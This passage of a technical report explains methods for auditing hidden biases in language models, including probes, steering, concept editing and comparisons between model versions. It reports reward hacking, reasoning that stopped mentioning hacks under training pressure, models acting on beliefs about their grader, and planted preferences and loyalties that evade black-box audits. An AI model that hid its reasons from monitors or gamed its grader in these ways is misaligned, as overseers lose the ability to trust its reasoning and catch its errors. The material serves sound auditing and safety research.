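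Grok 4.1 Fast, made by xAI, mentions demographics far more often than the other models. In one admissions case, it described an applicant as "likely underrepresented minority based on name" and counted this in her favour. Of the 30 attributes that the pipeline reported as unverbalized biases in at least one other model, it reported only three in Grok. Grok's openness explains only part of this difference. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute 10 of the 27 missing biases to Grok mentioning the attribute and 17 to the attribute having no significant effect.

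A model can also be unfair without appearing on the list. Grok cited one attribute about race in 67.5% of its ordinary admissions decisions, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the bias "operates identically in both models", but the pipeline had dropped this attribute for Grok before measuring its effect. Grok's loan decisions sometimes described demographics as "irrelevant to financial underwriting", and the filter could count this as a citation. If demographics still affected those decisions, the pipeline would report neither the bias nor the false denial. Auditors concerned mainly with the applicants should therefore also measure the effects of attributes that the model openly cites.

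Proxies cause the opposite problem. Some of the hiring edits signalled race by adding membership of Alpha Phi Alpha, a historically Black fraternity. If a model invites this candidate to an interview and cites community leadership but not race, the pipeline could report an unverbalized racial bias. But the stated reason may be true, if the model would have valued membership of any such organisation. Replacing the fraternity with a similar one that has no racial association would help test this. Leadership would be a good explanation if the interview rate stayed the same, but an incomplete one at best if the rate fell. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their filter does not recognise proxies.

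### Whether reasoning models disclose more

Models trained to reason at length may give fuller accounts of their reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues cite an experiment by Chua and Evans (2025), who added cues such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a cue influenced the answer, reasoning models acknowledged it 59% of the time and other models 7% of the time.

The advantage disappeared in the loan task. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model trained from the same base. Each had three unverbalized biases. The filter removed 97.0% of the attributes with significant effects for the reasoning model and 97.2% for the ordinary one, because the models cited them. The advantage may have disappeared because a planted cue is easier to put into words than a preference acquired gradually in training, but the comparison covers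 only one pair of models.

### Measuring the influence without the reasoning

Another option is to measure the bias without using the model's reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, does this for reward-seeking, the tendency of a model to do what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is sometimes obvious from the reasoning. When a user asked one model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model reasoned that it should choose an even number and answered 4. But a model can also act on such a belief without writing it down. The researchers therefore defined reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

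They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python) and the company's leadership preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed the two preferences. They then calculated

grader gap = share of list comprehensions if the grader prefers them − share if the grader prefers loops

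If the shares were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed the leadership instead would have a negative gap. Without this conflict, a model might use more list comprehensions just because the documents mentioned them often.

The method works like a counterfactual pair, but changes the model's beliefs instead of its prompt. In a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. Late in the run, the model's honesty in two tests also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its graders and found a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

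An auditor could adapt this design to other hidden influences, but would need to be able to train copies of the model. The experiment also does not show how often the models left the grader out of their reasoning, because the gap is the same whether they mentioned it or not.

### How training can silence the reasoning

Training can remove an influence from a model's written reasoning without removing it from the model's behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are solutions that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), reports that the reasoning failed to mention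 11.2% of these hacks at the start of training and 36.4% by the end.

Over the same period, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of hacked solutions became 26% more common. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent hacks rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large drop in hacking. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause of the decline in hacking terms.

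This was a small run, unconnected to any production model, and it involved reward hacks rather than biased judgments. But a similar mistake could plausibly hide a bias. If a developer penalised reasoning that mentioned an applicant's religion, the model might learn to stop mentioning it without learning to ignore it.

Training may also produce misleading reasoning without penalising the reasoning itself. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a model trained with a KL penalty learned to hack while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. The penalty discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour, so one possible explanation is that honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written. OpenAI similarly warns that a model's reasoning about oversight may not stay legible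 in its chain of thought throughout training.

### The case for reading it anyway

Reading the reasoning can still reveal most of the large influences on a decision. In one hiring test, living near the job raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 20 percentage points, and a stated willingness to learn raised it by 18. The model cited these attributes every time they flipped a decision. Among the 52 unverbalized biases in the three main tasks, where no prompt told the models to hide anything, the largest effect was 6 points. In the loan task, for the two models from the same base, the filter removed about 97% of the attributes with significant effects because the models cited them in more than 30% of flipped decisions. This doesn't mean the reasoning was 97% complete, since many of these attributes were ordinary lending criteria and the filter could remove an attribute even if a model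 left it out of most explanations.

Reading a model's reasoning is particularly useful for detecting behaviour that takes several steps to work out. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by stronger reasoning models in programming tasks. They found that monitoring the chain of thought could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. A model that cheats on a programming test usually has to find a weakness and plan how to exploit it, and much of that planning may appear in the text. A model can slightly prefer one loan applicant to another without planning to, so its reasoning may reveal less about that kind of bias.

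An auditor who reads the model's stated reasons also doesn't have to guess the attribute in advance. Grok's remarks about names would suggest testing for race to an auditor who had not thought of it. When a decision flips, comparing the two explanations can show which fact the model reinterpreted, such as the janitor's income. The auditor can then check any suspicion by running counterfactual pairs. However, an attribute's absence from the reasoning is not a good reason to skip testing for it.

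The reasoning may become less informative in newer models. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening.

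## Looking for the bias inside the model

A model can leave an influence out of its written reasoning, but anything that affects its decision must first affect its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Researchers who have the model's weights can record these numbers and check whether they contain information about an attribute such as race. They can also change the numbers to see whether the decision changes.

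### Reading an attribute from the activations

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, that is often several thousand long. Researchers usually look at the activations for the last token before the answer, because the model computes its answer from them and they can contain information from the whole text.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from these numbers. The researcher runs the model on many texts, records the activations h and labels each text with its attribute. For an attribute with two values, a linear probe computes

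P(attribute) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w contains one weight for each activation, w · h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, but does not change the language model.

A simpler method needs no training. The researcher averages the activations for each group and subtracts:

direction = mean activations for group A − mean activations for group B

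Suppose a layer had only two activations and produced these values for four loan applicants of religion A or B:

| Applicant | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| A, low income | 3 | 2 |
| A, high income | 7 | 2 |
| B, low income | 3 | 1 |
| B, high income | 7 | 1 |

The averages are (5, 2) and (5, 1), so the direction for religion is (0, 1). A probe with w = (0, 10) and b = −15 would give both A applicants a 99.3% probability of belonging to A, and both B applicants 0.7%. If the A applicants had earned more, with first activations of 4 and 8, the direction would have been (1, 1), a mixture of religion and income that counterfactual pairs prevent.

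With thousands of activations, a probe can succeed by memorising individual names. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, recommends comparing it with a probe trained on random labels. For a race probe, the researcher could sort the names into two arbitrary groups and train a second probe to tell those apart:

selectivity = accuracy for race − accuracy for the arbitrary groups

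If both probes do equally well, the race probe may only have learned which names belong on which list.

### Represented, able to matter, and used

An accurate probe does not show that the model uses the attribute. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode some properties they don't need for the task. A model trained on a lot of English text will probably encode that "Jamal" and "Greg" suggest different races, even if race does not affect its answers.

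| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The model represents the attribute | A probe predicts it in new texts, with high selectivity |
| The representation can affect the decision | Adding the attribute's direction changes the decision, and adding other directions of the same length does not |
| The attribute affects the decision in ordinary use | Counterfactual pairs show a shift, and removing the direction shrinks it |

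Adding a direction is called steering:

new activations = activations + strength × direction

The four loan applicants show why steering cannot establish that a model ordinarily uses religion in its decisions. One model might approve a loan whenever the first activation plus a tenth of the second exceeds 5. Religion then matters only for applicants whose first activation is between 4.8 and 4.9. Another model might approve a loan whenever the first activation exceeds 5 or the second exceeds 10. Without steering, religion never affects this model's decisions, because the second activation is always 1 or 2. Steering at a strength of 40 makes both models approve all four applicants, so it can't distinguish a slight bias from none.

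The opposite experiment removes the attribute and checks whether the model's behaviour changes, a test that *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced. For a direction u of length 1,

new activations = h − (h · u) u

This sets the second activation to zero for all four applicants, so nothing that remains distinguishes the religions.

Removal can also damage the model, so researchers need to compare it with removing random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) made this comparison in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, using grammatical information in BERT, an older language model. A common method removed 779 directions and cut the accuracy of word prediction from 94% to 9%, but removing 779 random directions cut it to 5%, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. When they removed 41 directions computed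 from group averages, accuracy fell to 79%, while removing 41 random ones left it at 94%. If removal has no effect, the model may still use the attribute, because it may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

### Equal approvals, different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for racial bias in a model that seemed to have none. They had Google's open model Gemma 3 12B decide on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one applicant had a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans.

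Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decision differed within only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. The 95% confidence interval for the paired difference runs from about −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points, which is good evidence that any average gap under this prompt is below 1 point. Tripathy and Buckmann also compared how strongly the model leaned towards approval and found no significant difference.

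The activations did differ between Black and White names. At each of the 48 layers, the researchers subtracted the White-name activations from the Black-name activations and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of the averaged vector grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

They then steered the model on 100 pairs, at strengths from 5 to 40. Gemma had approved 32 of the applicants with White names. When they pushed the model's activations for these applicants towards the Black average at strength 40, in layers 18 to 24, almost all the approvals became denials. Pushing the activations for approved applicants with Black names towards the White average changed few decisions, and neither push turned many denials into approvals.

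Qwen2.5 14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also had equal approval rates and a growing internal difference. However, it showed the opposite asymmetry, with steering most effective on applicants with Black names. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced no reliable reversals. The model became incoherent, and the two permitted answers together received less than half the probability.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that training taught the models to suppress a bias without eliminating it, and that auditing outputs alone is not enough.

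### What a fortyfold push shows

Changing the name on an application moves the activations, on average, by exactly the difference vector, and this left Gemma's approval rate essentially unchanged. The weakest steering in the experiment was five times as strong. The difference vector was about 1% of the size of the activations, so steering at strength 40 moved them by about 40% of their size, far more than any name would.

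*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether such large pushes imitate what a model normally does. The researchers steered a Llama model to translate English words into Spanish and a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense. The vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as long as the natural change in activations between a prompt with scrambled examples and one with correct examples. They produced 82% and 54% of the improvement gained by copying in the correct activations at all later layers. The same vectors produced less than 2% of that improvement when shortened to the natural length.

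Shih and colleagues also tried other directions of the same length. In Llama, none worked nearly as well as the translation vector. In Qwen, three directions computed from other contrasts or another task worked slightly better than the past-tense vector, at 61% to 67%, while a random direction reached 18%. A good control for steering therefore has to be as long as the real vector, and random directions alone are too easy a comparison.

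As a placebo test in the mortgage study, Tripathy and Buckmann built pairs from two White names or two Black names. The resulting difference vectors were much shorter than the original vector and reversed far fewer decisions. This is evidence that the original vector reflects a consistent contrast between the two groups of names, and not just the fact that the names differ. But the placebo vectors were still shorter after being multiplied by 40, and the researchers do not report scaling them to match the original's length. The tests therefore don't show whether other vectors of that length would also have turned approvals into denials.

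The failure of the reverse push is better evidence that the direction matters. It used a vector of the same length but left most approvals in place, so Gemma doesn't deny a mortgage after every large disturbance. It is less clear that the asymmetry reflects a prejudice, because the two models' asymmetries pointed different ways. They should have matched if both models had learned the same stereotype from similar text.

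Between layers 24 and 46, the difference vector also grew only about as fast as the activations themselves, since it was about 1% of their size at both layers. Tripathy and Buckmann describe the sudden drop in the last layer as a fail-safe against bias, but it may be an artefact, because the software library they used normally rescales the last layer's activations before returning them. The paired activations became slightly less similar in direction in that layer, which does not look like suppression.

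They also added the vector from layer 46 at layer 24, where it reversed every approval at a strength of only 10. They take this as proof that the later difference is relevant to the decision and not noise. The direction may well be relevant, but the layer-46 vector was already much longer, so the lower strength does not mean a smaller change to the activations.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a better-sized experiment, which traced how Gemma 3 computes the confidence it states in its answers by copying activations from one run of the model into another. The changed activations stayed within the range that ordinary texts produce. Copying them at one token recovered 24% of the effect on confidence, while copying them at the next token recovered none, although both changes disturbed the model about equally.

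The mortgage experiments therefore suggest that Gemma represents something associated with race and that a very large push along this direction can change its decisions. They do not show that race affects its mortgage decisions in ordinary use, and the 1,500 pairs are evidence against an average effect of any size. A difference in activations that never changes a decision is not a learned bias as defined here.

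The researchers' warning about output audits is still partly right, because a representation that has no effect on a model's answers under one prompt may affect them under another. The hiring models that Karvonen and Marks tested looked nearly fair until the prompt included details about a company. Some audits can also miss a bias because they count refusals as fair answers, and the bias appears only when researchers steer the model away from refusing. In both cases, though, the evidence of bias is the model's answers under the new conditions, not the existence of the representation.

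### From race to judgments of competence

It is unsurprising that a model represents a person's race, but more worrying if it represents people of one race as less competent. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in three small open models. They computed a direction for expertise by taking the average activations for sentences written from an expert's point of view and subtracting the average for sentences written from a novice's. A prompt's expertise score is how far its activations lie along this direction.

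The score shifted when users mentioned their race, gender or income while asking a work-related question. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. The reading level of the answers changed with income but hardly changed with race or gender. Stating a relevant occupation reduced many of the differences in the score.

Fuentes and Mueller also tested the direction on 111 résumés. Steering raised Gemma 2 2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75% or lowered it to 25%, but they found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups for any model.

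It may seem contradictory that race shifts the score and the score shifts hiring, but race does not shift hiring. The explanation may be the size of the shifts:

effect of race through the score = shift in the score due to race × change in hiring per unit of score

If changing a name moved the score by a fiftieth as much as steering did, and hiring responded in proportion, the hiring rate would change by half a percentage point. With 111 pairs, 10% of them discordant, an audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 8 percentage points. The hiring test is therefore much weaker evidence of fairness than the test on 1,500 mortgage pairs, and it could have missed a small but real bias. The score also meant different things in different models. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones.

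### Searching for a readable feature

A difference vector shows that two groups differ, but not what the difference consists of. A sparse autoencoder is a second model trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Ideally, one feature would mean something like "Black applicant", and an auditor could see when it was active.

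Tripathy and Buckmann tried this with autoencoders of about 16,000 features at four layers of Gemma 3. They looked for features whose activity varied with race after accounting for income, credit score and the other details. None of the features they found had a recognisable racial meaning. They suggest that the information may be spread across many features or that the autoencoders were too small.

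Size is probably not the whole explanation, because *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) found such features with autoencoders of the same size. The study used hospital notes and two Gemma 2 models. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, but in the larger model a single feature ranked a random Black patient's note above a random White patient's 72% of the time. The features responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

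Strengthening the feature raised the share of patients the models considered at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 and 80 percentage points. Strengthening the corresponding feature for White patients changed it by −1 and +9 points. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason. Switching the feature off cut the share of Black patients in invented cases of cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%, but was less successful at reducing bias when the models assessed real clinical notes.

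Even a feature with a convincing label needs further testing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) found that autoencoders with some parts replaced by random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones, for example 0.87 against 0.90 on the interpretability of their features. The failure to find a race feature in the mortgage decisions is therefore weak evidence about how Gemma represents race.

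### Removing race from biased decisions

Karvonen and Marks had a better starting point for showing that a model uses a representation, because their models were already making biased hiring decisions. They used affine concept editing, which moves every text to the same neutral point along an attribute's direction:

1. They collected activations for two groups, such as texts about Black and White people, and averaged each group at every layer.
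2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by how much that activation normally varies, so that a few very large activations did not dominate. They scaled the result to a length of 1, giving a direction u.
3. They calculated how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint of the two values.
4. While the model read the résumés, they changed its activations at every token and every layer:

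new activations = h − (h · u − midpoint) u

In the loan example, the midpoint is 1.5, so the activations (3, 2) and (3, 1) both become (3, 1.5). Simple removal would turn both into (3, 0), although the second component is never near zero in ordinary use. In practice, setting the component to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, while moving it to the midpoint did not.

The editing, applied to race and gender together, cut the gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 percentage points to below 2.5 in every test, and usually to below 1. Where the models had not been biased, it changed their average acceptance rates by at most 1.8%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

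This is stronger evidence than the mortgage experiment provided that the models use the information along these directions. The counterfactual pairs had already shown that race affected the decisions. The edit then moved the activations to a point between two ordinary groups, instead of far outside the normal range, and the gap almost disappeared while the models kept working. If the decisions had not depended on that information, the gap should have remained.

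The directions also came from a separate set of invented scenarios, not from the résumés. They still reduced the bias when only a college affiliation hinted at race, which suggests that the models turn names and colleges into partly the same internal signal. The researchers edited every layer, so the experiment does not show at which layer the bias arises. The directions may also contain information that is only correlated with race.

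In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) ran a similar test on Gemma 2B, an older and smaller model. In the role of a college admissions officer, the model accepted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of otherwise identical applicants with Black names. The researchers searched for a set of 500 directions that carried the influence of race. When they replaced each applicant's values along these directions with the average across races, their measure of bias fell by 58% in the admissions task and 38% in a hiring task.

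In a control test, removing 500 random directions made the model reject everyone. The measured bias was then zero, because all races had the same acceptance rate. A removal test can therefore seem to succeed when it has broken the model, so researchers have to check the overall acceptance rate as well as the gap between races.

Nguyen and Tan had less success transferring the directions. Directions from the admissions task also reduced bias in hiring, but when the researchers presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list, the edit cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. Karvonen and Marks's directions worked across different prompts, possibly because their models were larger and their edit was gentler. An auditor can't assume a direction found with one prompt will represent the same attribute in another.

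### What an internal search needs in advance

To train a probe or compute a direction, a researcher has to name the attribute and collect examples with and without it. A probe for race will not reveal that a model prefers applicants who write formally. Outside auditors also can't use these methods on models whose weights aren't public, such as GPT-5 or Claude, unless the developer gives them access.

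A more general probe can sometimes find a behaviour that nobody has described precisely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts a 2024 experiment on models with a hidden harmful behaviour that was switched on by a trigger in the prompt. Researchers asked questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and computed a direction from the answers "yes" and "no". They used no examples of the trigger or the behaviour, but the direction ranked a triggered prompt above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

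That worked because the trigger changed the activations greatly. A diffuse bias has no trigger, and the average difference in activations between the two versions of a mortgage application was only about 1% of the activations' size. An auditor who didn't know which attribute to test would not know which of many equally small differences to examine, but comparing the activations of two versions of the model can narrow the search.

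## Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers normally keep the earlier version of a model, so they can compare it with the version they have after training. If they suspect a bias involving a particular attribute, such as religion, the comparison shows whether the latest training caused the bias or the model already had it. If they don't suspect a particular attribute, they can use the differences between the two versions to decide what to test.

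### Trained in or inherited

For a known attribute, the auditor gives the same counterfactual pairs to both versions and subtracts one average effect from the other:

trained-in shift = average effect after training − average effect before training

| Judgment | Effect before | Effect after | Trained-in shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model 1, religion A compared with B | +3 points | +3 points | 0 |
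| Loan model 2, religion A compared with B | 0 | +3 points | +3 points |
| Trust ratings, people over sixty compared with younger people | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The two loan models now favour religion A equally, but only the second learned this bias in its latest training. In the trust ratings, training raised older people's scores, though the model still rates them lower than younger people.

Subtracting one version's bias from the other's combines the sampling errors of two measurements. Detecting a 0.1-point bias in the trust ratings took 785 pairs, or 1,570 answers. If the errors for the two versions are independent, detecting a 0.1-point change in that bias takes 1,570 pairs. Both versions have to rate both people in each pair, for a total of 6,280 answers.

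A gap in approval rates can also change because the model has become more lenient. If a model approves 53% of applicants of religion A and 50% of applicants of religion B, the odds of approval are about 13% higher for A. Suppose training raises B's approval rate to 95% and leaves A's advantage in odds unchanged. A's rate is then 95.5%, so the gap falls from 3 percentage points to 0.5, although religion affects the model's decisions as strongly as before. An auditor who compares odds as well as percentages will not mistake this for a reduction in bias.

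The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate versions of its Olmo models, which lets outsiders measure a bias after each stage of training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a misleading cue in the prompt made a model give a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly. In OLMo-2, the rate rose from 5.3% after pre-training to 57.7% after fine-tuning on example answers, the largest change between any two stages.

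Another bias can enter at a different stage of training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The preference barely changed during fine-tuning on example answers, then increased sharply during direct preference optimisation. A related model built for reasoning went through the same stages but did not acquire the preference. Its preference data compared strong reasoning with weak reasoning, while the first model's data compared chat replies, so the data is a more likely cause than the training method.

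*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler kind of preference, in which a model keeps giving one answer when many would do. Asked for a random popular butterfly, one version of Olmo-3-7B named the monarch 30 times out of 30. The researchers gave each version 4,442 such requests and counted those where one answer made up more than 65% of the replies. The share rose from 17.8% after pre-training to 35.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, 46.2% after direct preference optimisation and 51.5% after reinforcement learning.

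They also placed each request in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The share of requests with a preference that survived this rewording rose only from 9.8% to 12.6% between the first version and the last, while the share with a preference that didn't survive it rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Most of the increase therefore came from preferences that depended on how the request was worded. The number of robust preferences changed little, but some were replaced. Even among the most robust ones after fine-tuning, only 62.3% favoured the same answer as the pretrained model. The pretrained model also needed a different prompt format because it had not learned to follow instructions, which could account for part of the first increase.

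A model with a trained-in shift of zero can still be biased, because its earlier version may have had the same bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models' values differed depending on which family of base model they came from. These differences persisted when the researchers changed the source and amount of preference data.

### Can an audit of text alone find an unknown bias?

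Subtracting one effect from another requires an attribute to test. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, argue that without one, an auditor who only reads a model's answers cannot reliably find a narrow bias. Their argument has four premises:

1. The bias appears only on its own topic. On all other prompts, the model's text looks just like that of its earlier version.
2. The auditor does not know the topic, so nothing guides the choice of prompts towards it.
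3. The topic is a tiny share of everything the auditor could ask about, so an affordable audit will probably miss it.
4. The auditor sees only the text of the answers.

If all four hold, the audit will probably turn out the same whether the bias exists or not.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives the number of randomly chosen prompts needed to reach the topic at least once:

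prompts needed = ln(1 / acceptable chance of missing it) / share of prompts on the topic

If a topic makes up one prompt in ten thousand, it takes about 30,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. Even then, a single answer on the topic might look ordinary. Using earlier answers to choose each new prompt helps little in the worst case, because those answers contain no clue to the topic until a prompt happens to reach it.

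Some experiments fit this argument. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question the models failed to detect a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it favoured. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the answers of two versions of a model, one of which had learned to assume that the user was a woman. Neither of the two methods tested found this assumption, because it rarely showed in the answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts. The differences they did find were real but were only side effects of the training.

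The second premise is the easiest to doubt, because auditors do not choose prompts at random from everything people might ask. Someone looking for odd preferences will soon ask about favourite foods and animals. In the experiments by Talaei and colleagues, one auditing agent found the hidden preference from text alone in about a third of its sessions. The argument is stronger for topics that nobody would think to raise.

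The main reply concerns the fourth premise. Training on one topic changes weights that the model also uses for other topics, so it slightly shifts the probabilities of words in answers to unrelated prompts. Suppose the probability that an answer to one such prompt begins with a certain word rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. An auditor who compared sampled answers would need about 23,500 from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but one who can read the probabilities can see it directly.

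Shifts in a model's output probabilities are easy to detect. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) found that the probabilities for a single token of output could reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. But their test shows only that a model has changed. Any training shifts thousands of probabilities at once, so an auditor still has to find out whether some of the shifts add up to a preference.

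### Distill to Detect

Talaei and colleagues try to collect these scattered shifts into a preference strong enough to appear in ordinary answers. They start with the base model, keep its weights fixed and attach a small add-on called a cartridge. This is a set of adjustable numbers that each layer of the model treats as if they came from extra text before the prompt, so it works like a system prompt written in numbers instead of words. They then train the cartridge to make the base model imitate the suspect model on 5,000 everyday prompts. The objective is to minimise

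loss = average over prompts of KL(suspect model ‖ base model with cartridge)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over tokens of P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

The measured difference is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. The cartridge has at most a few million adjustable numbers, compared with 3 billion in the model, so it cannot copy every difference and mainly captures the largest consistent ones. The auditor then questions the base model with its cartridge instead of questioning the suspect model.

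The theory behind the method assumes that the change in each token's log-probability has two parts:

total shift = coherent bias + residual

The coherent bias pushes the same few words in the same direction on many prompts. The residual contains all the other effects of training, spread thinly over many directions. The key assumption is that the bias lies within the few largest patterns in the total shift, which a small add-on will learn first. The theorem then gives the ratio between the push towards the bias words that the add-on keeps and the push in the suspect model:

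concentration ratio = 1 − (push from the dropped residual / total push in the suspect model)

For example, the coherent bias might raise the log-probability of "owl" by 1.0 on unrelated prompts while the residual lowers it by 0.8, for a net increase of 0.2. If the cartridge keeps all of the bias but drops three quarters of the residual, the net increase becomes 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The preference is then 1 − (−0.6 / 0.2) = 4 times as strong as in the suspect model. A cartridge that is too small loses part of the bias, and one that is too large also copies the residual. Talaei and colleagues tried lengths from 4 to 64 tokens and found the strongest amplification at 16.

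The theorem follows from the assumption by simple algebra, so its value depends on whether real models meet the assumption. In the owl model, the eight largest patterns contained 86% of the push towards owl words but only 51% of the total shift. This supports the claim that the bias is concentrated, but it also gives a concentration ratio of 0.86, and the theorem predicts amplification only above 1. The measurement therefore does not show that a residual was hiding the preference.

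### What the amplified models revealed

To test the method, the researchers used subliminal learning to give Llama-3.2-3B a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. They trained it on number sequences to match a teacher model that had a biased system prompt. They chose versions that named the favourite when asked about animals or sodas but hardly ever mentioned it otherwise. Two investigator agents, Petri and the AuditBench Investigator, then questioned each model in 30 sessions. The table shows the share of sessions in which the agents named the right preference.

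| Model questioned | Owls: Petri | Owls: AuditBench | Fanta: Petri | Fanta: AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37% | 13% | 33% | 17% |
| Base model with cartridge | 70% | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| Base model with LoRA | 10% | 6% | 47% | 20% |
| Fully retrained copy | 17% | 11% | 47% | 40% |

The larger add-ons had also learned the Fanta preference. When asked directly about sodas, the models with LoRA and full retraining named Fanta 70% and 74% of the time. Talaei and colleagues suggest that these copies had enough capacity to also imitate the suspect model on other topics, where it doesn't show the preference.

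Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because lowering LoRA's rank did not help. Petri's detection rate for Fanta stayed between 33% and 47% at ranks from 1 to 256. The researchers also point out that the cartridge suits the way they planted the preferences. Each preference began as a system prompt, and a cartridge can reproduce that prompt's internal effect. Detection rates were still 97% to 100% when the prompt described an owl without naming it, even when the prompt was 272 tokens long. But the source was still a prompt, so the method may work less well on a bias that came from a faulty reward model.

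After the model was trained further on school mathematics, Petri still detected the preference in 28 of 30 sessions with a cartridge. On another model, Qwen3-4B, the cartridge raised the detection rate from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta, so Petri still missed each preference in most sessions.

Talaei and colleagues report no test on clean models, so the false-positive rate is unknown, but it could be substantial. Petri's instructions stated that the model had a planted preference, and two of the five versions listed animals, drinks and brands among the things to ask about. In roughly 25% of sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If a bias were accepted whenever at least one of ten sessions reported it, a false report this common would be accepted 94% of the time. The researchers therefore look for a preference that recurs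 across sessions, but without a cartridge, the true preferences recurred only slightly more often than the false one.

An auditor who has the earlier version can easily check such reports by asking both models about nuclear energy and about owls. With this check, the text audit alone would probably have exposed Llama's owl preference, since it was named in about 11 of the 30 sessions with the unamplified model.

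### The Activation Difference Lens

The same kind of trace appears in a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 random web texts before and after fine-tuning. At a middle layer, they computed the average difference for each of the first five tokens:

difference at token j = average over texts of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before fine-tuning)

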